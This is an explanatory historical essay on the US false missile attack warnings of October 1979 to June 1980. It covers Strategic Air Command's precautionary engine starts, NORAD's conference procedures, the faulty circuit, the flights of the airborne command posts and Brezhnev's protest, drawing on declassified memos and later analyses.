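# Precautionary military alerts during false attack warnings, and the risk that they escalate

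## Why do forces act before a warning is confirmed?

A precautionary alert action is a step that armed forces take on an unconfirmed warning of attack, to protect weapons or commanders in case the warning is true. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the United States' nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, took one on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, a display at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Jimmy Carter, the count quickly reached 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The order went to every bomber, tanker and command-aircraft crew on alert, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated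 two days later.

A faulty circuit was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have carried only zeros. This was a false warning, meaning an indication of attack, from any cause, when no attack is under way. Officers had reason to doubt the warning almost at once, because SAC telephoned NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America, and NORAD had no sign of a launch. The engine start was normal SAC practice. According to the Department of Defense memo to Carter, SAC begins these steps even when it knows the data are ambiguous.

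### The minutes available

Strategic Air Command (SAC) built its routine around the fear that a surprise attack would catch its bombers parked. Its commander, General Thomas Power, wrote to his crews in November 1957 that he expected a few hours of warning against an attack by aircraft, but "a mere fraction of an hour" once ballistic missiles came into service (letter reprinted in SAC's official history of its alert operations, Strategic Air Command, 1991). That month he told the press that his crews could take off within 15 minutes.

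By 1980, waiting 15 minutes to confirm a warning could leave bombers too little time to react. A land-based Soviet missile took about 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated the June incidents. Submarines could fire from much closer. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, gives the shortest flight time as 15 minutes, and possibly less for targets near the coast. Planners at the time estimated that a bomber on alert needed three to six of those minutes to react.

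Waiting for confirmation can quickly use up the time crews need to escape. Suppose a submarine's missile takes ten minutes to reach an airbase, the first report takes one minute to reach SAC, and the crews need six minutes to get away. If the controller then waits more than three minutes, some aircraft will not escape in time. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to Carter on 13 June, estimates that officers needed two to three minutes to recognize a false display on 3 June 1980, although the sensors were working and showed nothing. Even a quick and correct judgment could therefore take about as long as the controller could safely wait.

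Command aircraft on the ground, like bombers, needed warning to take off before an attack reached them. These aircraft, called airborne command posts, allowed leaders or commanders to direct forces if their headquarters were destroyed. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command system early in an attack, after which the country would depend mostly on whatever had taken off in time. Only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, so an attack that cut the president off from the forces might prevent retaliation altogether. SAC had kept one of its own command posts in the air around the clock since February 1961, with a general aboard. Other command aircraft, including the president's at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, waited on the ground.

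### How the system detected and checked an attack

Satellites with infrared sensors were the first to detect a launch. They picked up the heat of the burning rocket motor, which operators compared with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other sources on the Earth's surface and in the atmosphere give off similar heat and could cause false indications. Making the system less sensitive would have reduced these but risked missing a real launch. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem."

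Ground radars came next. They bounce radio waves off the missile, so they do not depend on the motor's heat. The newest type, PAVE PAWS, could detect missiles fired from submarines off the east and west coasts within minutes of launch, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, an older chain built to detect land-based missiles, would pick them up several minutes later. Another radar would detect them again in the last phase of their flight.

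Engineers call this arrangement dual phenomenology because the two detections rest on different physical effects. One accident rarely produces both. A hot spot on the ground can set off a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar no object to track through space. Space debris falling out of orbit can cause a false radar warning, as happened in October 1979, but it has no burning rocket motor for an infrared sensor to detect. When both kinds of sensor detect an apparent attack, the officers have confirmation in the strict sense, meaning evidence of a real attack that is independent of the first warning.

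Radar confirmation of a satellite warning arrives late. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, says the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a missile attack and the older radar chain about 15. In a real attack by land-based missiles, the satellites would therefore report the launch at least ten minutes before the missiles came within radar range. During that time, the lack of a radar detection would not show that the warning was false. The gap was shorter for submarine-launched missiles, but so was the time available to respond.

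The data then went to four command posts: NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; SAC's in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data directly to all four, while every other sensor reported only to NORAD. NORAD ran its own analysis and sent the results to the other three, so their duty officers could compare two displays of a submarine attack.

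Comparing the displays was a good defense against computer faults. In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979), Brzezinski's military assistant, forwarded Brown's account of an incident that November, when test data on NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles while satellites and radars, all working normally, detected nothing matching them. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within a minute. But if a satellite itself had mistaken something for a missile, two displays that drew on it would both have shown the missile, and comparing them would not have exposed the error.

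### Three levels of conference

When a sensor registered anything that might matter, officers at the four posts held a conference call. The table lists the three levels of call, with Hart and Goldwater's description and count of each.

| Conference | Who takes part | What it sets in motion | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | Duty officers | Evaluation of sensor data | 1,544 | 2,159 |
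| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | Evaluation, until NORAD's commander judges whether a threat exists | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | First steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Presidential involvement | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine calls a day in 1979 and nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators did not explain the rise. Every call followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change in how the sensors were arranged. A possible threat came up about every five days in 1979 and about twice as often in 1980. There is much less evidence about errors inside the computers and communication lines. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year, but nobody had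 kept records before June 1980.

Most indications reached only a few duty officers. Forces began to respond when officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. On 3 June 1980, for example, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff because of such a conference. If NORAD then expressed medium or high confidence that the threat was real, the call was to become a Missile Attack Conference immediately.

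In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (SIOP was the US plan for nuclear war), Odom (1979) described a call with NORAD at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after a west-coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile. Odom listened to NORAD repeating that it had high confidence in the system and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact passed, and the officer in charge did not take the matter higher. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

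Accounts differ on how many Threat Assessment Conferences there were. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists five, including one for the repeat of the fault on 6 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater's count of four is better, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that same day, records that officers contained the incident below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. The Department of Defense memo also mentions only a Missile Display Conference. The four had different causes: the debris of October 1979, the test data of that November, the faulty circuit of June 1980, and a real Soviet launch in March 1980. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that the possible paths of one missile in that launch took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.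 The call ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. The sensors had detected a real launch, but the warning was still false because no attack was under way.

SAC could alert its bombers before a conference was called, because its standing instruction required its duty officer to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of missile attack. The conferences governed how far up the chain of command a warning went. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called the first conference at least twelve minutes after the false display had appeared at SAC. By then, the bomber crews had had their orders for ten minutes.

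### Ground alert and the price of waiting on the runway

Brown's memo of 13 June explains where that rule came from. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC kept some bombers on airborne alert, flying with nuclear weapons aboard. A bomber already in the air does not need warning to survive an attack on its base. At the end of 1962, SAC had twelve B-52s on airborne alert.

The patrols were expensive and dangerous. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker over Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off, and cleanup crews shipped 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. Two years later another bomber crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) gave up the flights soon afterward. According to SAC's history, the accidents contributed to the decision but would not have been enough by themselves; cost had become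 unacceptable, and a missile force that could survive an attack had freed the bombers for other work. Brown gave Carter a different but compatible reason. Warning had become good enough to get the bombers off the ground in time, so the United States could keep them on ground alert, armed and parked on the runway with crews close by.

At the end of both 1979 and 1980, 101 bombers, about a quarter of the force, stood on ground alert. Their survival depended on taking off within minutes. Brown wrote that their alert status therefore "must be elevated on any missile warning indication," however unlikely the cause might look afterward. Airborne alert kept a small force in the air that no false warning could disturb, but it constantly used fuel, wore out aircraft and risked crashes. Ground alert was cheaper and safer from day to day, but it made the bombers' readiness depend on the warning system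 and its errors.

Forces also took precautions during less famous events. Brown told Carter that duty officers quickly dismissed most of the events they discussed, including Soviet test launches, because the tracks generally pointed in a harmless direction. In a few cases, SAC alerted crews or started engines because of how long the event lasted or what kind of event it was.

Hart and Goldwater judged the engine start of 3 June "a prudent step" and thought that SAC's commander must have the authority to order it. That seems right for bombers on ground alert, because an order delayed until the warning is certain may come too late to save them. But the argument takes the bombers' basing as given, and it covers the danger to the aircraft but not how an adversary who noticed the order might react.

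### Purpose, reversibility and visibility

The risk of a precaution depends first on its purpose. Protective steps keep forces or commanders alive, while offensive steps move toward striking the enemy. Brown insisted that the measures of June 1980 were not even the start of a retaliatory attack, and Hart and Goldwater noted that many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control, lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it on a bombing mission. The distinction holds for orders and authority, but it is less clear for hardware, because a bomber has to start its engines whether it is going to escape or to attack.

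Some alert steps can be reversed, including some offensive ones. Crews can shut down engines, as they did on 3 June, and a bomber that has taken off can return, even if it was sent toward its target. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Brown relied heavily on reversibility when he assured Carter that nothing irreversible had happened and that there was no chance of an irretrievable act based on ambiguous computer data.

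Precautionary steps also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. A secure telephone conference reveals very little. Crews running to their aircraft, engines turning on an open airfield or a command post taking off reveal much more, though whether a foreign government detects any of this depends on where its sensors are at that moment. A step's visibility does not reliably indicate its purpose or whether it can be reversed. The takeoff of an airborne command post is protective and can be reversed by landing, but it is among the easiest steps for another country to notice.

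In the answers he recommended for the public, Brown addressed the purpose and reversibility of the June measures. He also called them far short of the airborne alert that SAC had flown continuously 15 to 20 years before. They did involve a lower level of readiness, but a hundred bombers starting their engines in the middle of the night is a change, unlike a daily patrol, which an adversary can get used to.

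## What did US forces do during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

Enough records survive to reconstruct six false warnings of missile attack between October 1979 and June 1980. In four of them, aircraft started their engines, taxied or took off. As far as the declassified records show, no bombers took off.

Most of the evidence consists of short memos that Odom, Brown and their staffs wrote within days of each event. Budura (1980), a staff officer at NORAD, also listed clock times for June 1980 in the talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*. In 2023, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared the June papers on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, and combined their times into one timeline.

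| Date | Cause | What moved | On whose order | How soon | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | False track on one radar, perhaps from space debris | Nothing on record | – | – | The predicted time of impact passed |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on NORAD's live display | Ten fighters | NORAD | At once | Recall within a few minutes |
| | | President's airborne command post took off | Unknown | Within minutes | Unknown |
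| 14 March 1980 | Real Soviet training launch with an ambiguous track | SAC changed its readiness | SAC | Two minutes before the conference opened | Unknown; the conference lasted five minutes |
| | | President's airborne command post taxied | Unknown | As the conference opened | Unknown |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty circuit at NORAD | Nothing | – | – | The display cleared after six seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | Same circuit | SAC's alert crews started engines | SAC's senior controller | 2 minutes | SAC ended the alert after 33 minutes |
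| | | President's airborne command post taxied | Automatic on notice of the threat | Unclear | The Pentagon's watch officer stopped it before takeoff |
| | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off | Pacific Command | 26 minutes | It stayed up for several hours |
| 6 June 1980 | Same circuit | SAC's alert crews started engines | SAC | 2 minutes | SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes |

### October and November 1979

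US forces seem to have done nothing on 3 October 1979, although a Threat Assessment Conference normally set off steps to protect them. The radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the west coast, had reported a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles out at sea. Odom told Brzezinski that, strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have opened a more urgent conference with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but decided against it. Neither Odom nor, a year later, Hart and Goldwater mentioned any aircraft, so either nobody started the protective steps or nobody thought them worth recording.

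The cause is less certain than the official reports suggest. Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and GAO repeated this in almost the same words. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski that a falling Soviet object looked "less probable" after further investigation. There was no evidence of a malfunction either, and the radar's software should have been able to tell a falling object from a missile. Odom expected that the cause might stay unknown indefinitely. The senators wrote a year later and may have had a better answer, but they gave no evidence for it. Space debris is a reasonable guess, because another radar had mistaken debris for a missile, with "high confidence", a few weeks before.

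The alarm of 9 November 1979 began at about 10:50 a.m. Washington time. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. The same picture appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off immediately. The president's airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense aboard.

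NORAD had seen the risk of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, but did not get one for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's summary of NORAD's briefing to Senator Hart that December. NORAD's commander was still unsure in March 1980 whether a person, the computer or both had caused the leak, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

The fighters were already in the air by the time the alarm was judged false, but sources disagree about how long that took. In the account that Odom forwarded to Brzezinski, Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data was on the screens for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Both accounts could be right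 if Brown timed the judgment of the officers on the conference and the foundation timed NORAD's formal assessment.

The larger disagreement is about the bombers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, wrote that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered an increased alert for any US nuclear force. The U.S. Department of State's *TNF* (1979), a secret cable that briefed the NATO allies on the incident, also reports that no strategic nuclear unit took any step toward a higher alert.

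Brown's account is more credible than the later ones. His memo was top secret and went to the president, and in the same passage he admitted that the fighters and the command post had taken off and that "mistakes were made". If he had been covering up a bomber alert, he would probably not have admitted the rest. The later accounts may have confused November 1979 with June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines, but this is a guess.

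The cable to NATO adds less support than it seems to, because it drew on Defense Department information, so it isn't independent evidence, and because it was wrong about why the fighters took off. It said that a small number of air defense aircraft had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time" and that none of them carried nuclear weapons. There had been no prior alert, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the false warning itself had sent the fighters up. The National Security Archive notes his finding beside its copy of the cable. The State Department had a motive to make the incident look orderly. NATO ministers were to decide on new nuclear missiles for Europe that December, and the department expected Moscow to use the incident to make the allies doubt American control of nuclear weapons.

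If Brown was right about the bombers, SAC's behavior is a little puzzling. In November its screens showed a large attack written to look realistic, yet it started no engines, despite its standing instruction. Seven months later it started the engines of the whole alert force in response to a display that made no sense. Brown's explanation for November was that SAC officers saw within a minute that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but they had the same evidence in June. SAC may have tightened its rule after November, or different controllers may have read the rule differently. The declassified papers do not show which explanation is correct.

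### March 1980

There really were missiles in the air during the third alarm, on the evening of 14 March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, produced the ambiguous track. Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles, which the Soviet Navy fired as part of troop training. Odom, writing the next day, mentioned two tracks. (The senators date the event to 15 March, probably because 9:32 p.m. in Washington was already 2:32 a.m. on the 15th in Greenwich Mean Time.)

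Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30, but Odom did not say how. At 9:32, the Threat Assessment Conference opened and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Odom, who was on the line within a minute, thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but he heard enough of the conversation to consider holding it prudent.

Of the six cases, this one gives the best reason for a precaution. The first sensor had detected a real launch, so a second sensor could not have exposed the warning as false. Only more seconds of tracking could show where the missiles were going, and SAC used those seconds to get ready.

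### The faulty circuit

The fault behind the next three alarms first appeared on 28 May 1980. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and listed the older radar chain that watched for land-based missiles as the source. At nearly the same time, the screen at Fort Ritchie, the Pentagon's alternate command post, showed 9,000. The screens at NORAD and in the Pentagon showed nothing. According to the Department of Defense memo to Carter, officers recognized an anomaly immediately and took no alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. NORAD had not found the fault when it recurred six days later.

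Times in the table below are in minutes after the first false display at SAC on 3 June. The table combines Budura's clock times, as Podvig read them, with the Department of Defense memo and the senators' report.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC's controller sends all alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
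| 3 | NORAD reports "all clear": no sensor has detected a launch |
| 4 | SAC's screen has cleared, and SAC orders a new posture, probably engines off with crews aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a Missile Display Conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
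| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD issues its formal "no" |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

These intervals are more certain than the time of day. The senators give 2:26 a.m., but Budura puts the first display at 0525, in a time zone that Podvig could not identify.

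If the order at minute 4 was the order to shut down, the engines ran for only a couple of minutes. The crews then sat in their aircraft for almost half an hour. Nothing on record suggests SAC restarted the engines at minute 6, when many more missiles appeared. SAC's telephone call to NORAD is also in doubt. Hart and Goldwater place it before the order to start engines, but Podvig could not find the call in any other source. If the senators are right, SAC started the engines after NORAD had told it the sensors were detecting nothing.

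It is less clear when the president's airborne command post prepared to take off. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski circulated, the aircraft began its emergency launch steps automatically after a report of a large number of submarine-launched missiles, and taxied into position. By then those missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's consoles, and the senior watch officer told the aircraft to hold. The consoles had shown no submarine-launched missiles until minute 12, and shortly after the first conference opened they switched to 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already hit. The taxiing therefore fits better around the time of that switch than in the first four minutes, when SAC's screen filled and cleared, which is where Podvig places these events.

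That later timing would also explain why one command aircraft stopped while the other took off. This puzzled Podvig, who assumed that both had received the same order at the same moment. More likely, the president's aircraft was responding to a display that soon changed, and the Pacific one to the conference that opened at minute 24. Podvig also cites a note that the president's aircraft "didn't move", but the White House memo containing that remark is dated 6 June and describes that afternoon.

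The sources agree that NORAD had judged the information false at minute 15, eleven minutes before the Pacific aircraft took off. They differ on whether NORAD's final confirmation came before the takeoff, as the senators thought, or three minutes after it, as Budura's times imply. The National Security Archive calls the reasons for the launch mysterious, but the Department of Defense memo attributes it simply to the conference.

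*The New York Times* reported on 18 June that missile crews had also gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had been informed, but the official fact sheets mention neither, so both reports remain doubtful. NORAD's fighters stayed on the ground this time, and the president's command aircraft stopped short of taking off, which suggests that someone had acted on Brown's promise after November to review the launch procedures for both.

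NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error, and added a software check to catch it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the check did not identify it at once. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's showed six and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC sounded the alarm that sent its crews running, and in the same minute the Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" three and a half minutes after the first display, and the conference closed half a minute later. SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. False numbers kept arriving until minute 14, and SAC ended its alert at minute 17. According to the White House memo, written the same day, only "some" SAC crews started their engines. The Department of Defense and the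 senators, whose later accounts had more time to get this right, describe the alert crews as a whole.

Budura's chronology also lists nothing above a Missile Display Conference for 6 June, so GAO's listing of a Threat Assessment Conference that day is almost certainly an error. GAO was also careless elsewhere in the list, where it attributes both the October 1979 and March 1980 alarms to the Mount Hebo radar.

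The cause of the June 1980 alarms is not fully certain. A faulty circuit inserting stray 2s would explain the false counts of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles very well but, as Podvig points out, not the six missiles on the Pentagon's screen or the 9,000 at Fort Ritchie. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The circuit is still the best explanation, because nothing else accounts for all the 2s.

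### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these months comes from *From the Shadows* (1996), a memoir by Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA. The National Security Archive quotes from it. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom then called back and put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

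Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes in the computer, which points to 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive used in 2012. WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* reports that Brzezinski dated the call to 19 November in a 2013 interview. Neither date fits well, because the 9 November alarm came mid-morning and no known alarm falls on the 19th. The October alarm did come at night, but Odom's memo from that day shows that Brzezinski was not on the line.

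That leaves 3 June 1980, the date that Kimball's article now gives. The hour fits, and so does the figure of 2,200, which is the kind of number that a circuit writing stray 2s would produce. Odom was also listening to the conference call that night. The National Security Archive quotes his comment: "I monitored the call last night – eerie."

The details of the story are doubtful. In October Odom had explained that the White House switchboard alerted him at a level of warning that came up two or three times a year. That matches Threat Assessment Conferences, since Missile Display Conferences took place daily. On 3 June the Threat Assessment Conference opened at minute 24, nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false, and lasted eight minutes. It is hard to fit three calls and a growing attack into that. Perhaps someone alerted Odom earlier than usual, but it seems more likely that he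 did telephone Brzezinski on 3 June and that the countdown was exaggerated in the retelling. Either way, SAC was not launching its planes. According to the Department of Defense memo, none of them even taxied on either day in June.

### Why forces moved on warnings that officers doubted

Officers at every command post doubted the June warnings within minutes, but forces moved anyway. Satellite and radar readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers could see that the computer showed 200 missiles while the sensors showed none. According to the Department of Defense memo, the duty officers were aware "from the beginning" that this was probably a false alarm. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater the same in interviews, adding that the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce and that different command posts were seeing different attacks.

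SAC's controller could act alone and on ambiguous data. The controller only had to decide whether the screen showed an indication of attack. The conferences, which ran separately and more slowly, assessed whether that indication was credible.

The senators defended the engine start as prudent and thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had caught the machines' error. Podvig partly agrees, writing that sending crews to their aircraft on 3 June was arguably reversible and had no potential to escalate on its own. He finds the alarm of 6 June much harder to excuse, because by then everyone knew that the system was generating false messages.

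The flight times support that distinction. On 3 June the first display showed submarine-launched missiles, so a controller who took it at all seriously had almost no time to spare. On 6 June the display showed land-based missiles on the older radar chain, which gave about 15 minutes of warning. NORAD formally answered "no" after three and a half minutes. Even if the attack had been real, SAC could have waited for that answer and still had time to get the aircraft away.

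A trained controller could also have spotted an inconsistency in the 6 June display. The satellites should have reported 2,000 land-based missiles at least ten minutes before the radars did, but they had reported none. The data that SAC received directly from the satellites and the newer coastal radars showed no missiles either, which counted against a simultaneous attack from submarines. The instruction to act on *any* indication took no account of this evidence, or of whether the display left three minutes to spare or ten.

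The command aircraft in the Pacific took off for a different reason. Raising the call on 3 June to a Threat Assessment Conference was the signal for forces elsewhere to start protecting themselves. The senators report that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. If so, a step meant to calm things down led the aircraft to take off, because the crew in the Pacific knew only that the conference had begun.

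Podvig calls the senators' explanation "way too generous". He asks why the officers could not have ended the incident at a lower level, and much sooner, if every command post was already convinced that the data were wrong. The Department of Defense memo gives another reason for the conference, that the duty officer wanted an assessment from NORAD. But NORAD had given its assessment nine minutes earlier. It had by then told the others in three different forms, counting the disputed telephone call, that there was no attack, and it did so once more before the conference closed.

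Podvig also argues that even the Missile Display Conferences of 3 and 6 June should not have taken place. That seems too strict, because such calls were routine, moved no forces, and let the command posts compare screens over the telephone and find out that each was seeing a different attack. On 6 June the call took two minutes to do this. His criticism is much more convincing for the Threat Assessment Conference, where checking again led to an emergency takeoff.

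Ending an alert took longer than starting one. On 6 June the conference closed at minute 4, but SAC kept its crews in their aircraft for another 13 minutes, which Podvig finds hard to justify. Budura's chronology makes the delay more understandable, since false numbers kept appearing until three minutes before SAC stood down. With the engines off, the wait did little harm. Still, it means that SAC was relying on the screen rather than on NORAD, whose job was to say whether the screen was right. SAC had also waited on 3 June, standing down a minute after the conference closed.

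Podvig thinks the underlying problem was the checklists, which gave officers a procedure for a threat and one for no threat, but none for a display they did not trust. Nobody felt free to invent one. The checklists were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and Podvig thinks this assumption also influenced the officers' judgment when they did use it. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything."

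October 1979 is some evidence against such a bleak reading. That night the duty officer did not follow the rule that called for a more urgent conference, so people could override their checklists, at least when that meant doing less. But the duty officer was deciding whether to wake the country's leaders, while SAC's controller was deciding whether to start some engines. It takes more nerve to skip a step on a checklist when the step seems minor and skipping it could mean losing the bomber force.

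Hart and Goldwater worried about the reverse problem. They noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came just after stray data. Brown had a similar fear, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. These are serious reasons not to let officers dismiss a warning lightly, but Podvig observes that they also make it harder for an officer to report that a display is malfunctioning, even when the fault is obvious.

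The check that let officers dismiss the false numbers in June 1980 relied on the sensors showing nothing at all. Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, could have made officials more nervous and led them to launch bombers or do something worse. A launch at the same moment is not far-fetched, since the sensors had tracked a real Soviet launch in March 1980, less than three months before the circuit failed.

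White House confidence in the military's own account was limited. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written in June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission at once, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone." His reasons were partly political. He expected public critics to dismiss an in-house review by Brown, and hoped that a Republican chairman would make the matter bipartisan. He also wanted command arrangements that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

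## What did the Soviet Union know, and how did it respond?

The Soviet government complained about the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, but no declassified record shows that it raised the readiness of its own forces in response, a step known as a counter-alert. This is more reassuring if Soviet intelligence detected the American alerts while they were under way. If Moscow learned of them from newspapers days later, its commanders had no ongoing alert to respond to.

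### What Soviet intelligence could have detected

The National Security Archive thinks Soviet leaders surely read about the November alarm in the US press, but says it "is not so clear" whether their intelligence had already detected it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He describes several Soviet false alarms but no Soviet reaction to the American ones. A Russian memoir, or American intercepts of Soviet military traffic from the days around the alarm, might still show what the Soviet Union knew and how it responded.

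The Soviet missile warning system could not have detected a bomber starting its engines on an American runway. Its radars, none of which were stationed near the United States, searched for incoming missiles. Its warning satellites, which formally entered service only in December 1982, were designed to detect missile launches. To find out, Soviet intelligence would have had to intercept radio traffic, track aircraft in flight or have someone watching a base.

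The bomber crews were the hardest to detect, because they never left the ground. If SAC sent any orders by radio, a listening station might have noticed a burst of messages even if it couldn't read them, but the declassified papers do not record how SAC sent its orders. A person near the airfield could have heard the engines, but would have had to tell Moscow very quickly. Such an observer might also have taken the noise for training, since Brown told Carter that crews frequently practiced the same procedure.

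Aircraft in flight were easier to detect. In November the ten American and Canadian fighters took off from three bases, according to NZPA-Reuter's June 1980 news report *Second false ‘alert’*, but they were back within minutes. The president's airborne command post was a more unusual sight, though it is not known how long it stayed up. Soviet intelligence was most likely to notice the flight on 3 June, when the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii and flew for several hours. That flight was also the least justified, because NORAD had already judged the warning false before takeoff.

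Soviet intelligence would also have needed time to interpret anything it picked up. Even the Pentagon's duty officer, with direct lines to every command post, needed 14 minutes to open a conference on 3 June. Operators at a Soviet listening station would have had to recognize the traffic as unusual, report it and persuade someone in Moscow that it mattered. They would have had at most 33 minutes to do this in June, and less than six in November. Soviet intelligence may have recorded traces of these alerts and worked out later what they were, but it probably did not understand them in time for commanders to act, except perhaps in the case of the Pacific aircraft.

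Soviet intelligence was probably also watching less closely than it soon would. Detecting preparations for a nuclear strike became the KGB's "main objective" only from 1981, according to a secret speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018).

The known Soviet complaints all concern alarms that newspapers had covered. There is no known complaint about the March 1980 alarm. The Soviet government may not have noticed it, or may have preferred not to discuss an alarm that its own missiles had caused.

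### Brezhnev's message

News of the November alarm reached American newspapers on 11 November. *The New York Times* reported that officials were skeptical of the alert and did not think it urgent enough to notify top government or military officials, according to the opening lines reproduced in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

Two days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and gave him an oral message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Some later accounts date the visit to 14 November, but Vance (1979) described it to Carter in a memo dated the 13th and attached the text of the message.

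Brezhnev objected to the false signal, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger," and to the alert it triggered. He was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter or his secretary of defense, or any other responsible official. He wrote that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without the president knowing. He wanted such errors ruled out, "not 99, but all 100 per cent." He did not accept the computer as an excuse, because people had made the decisions that followed.

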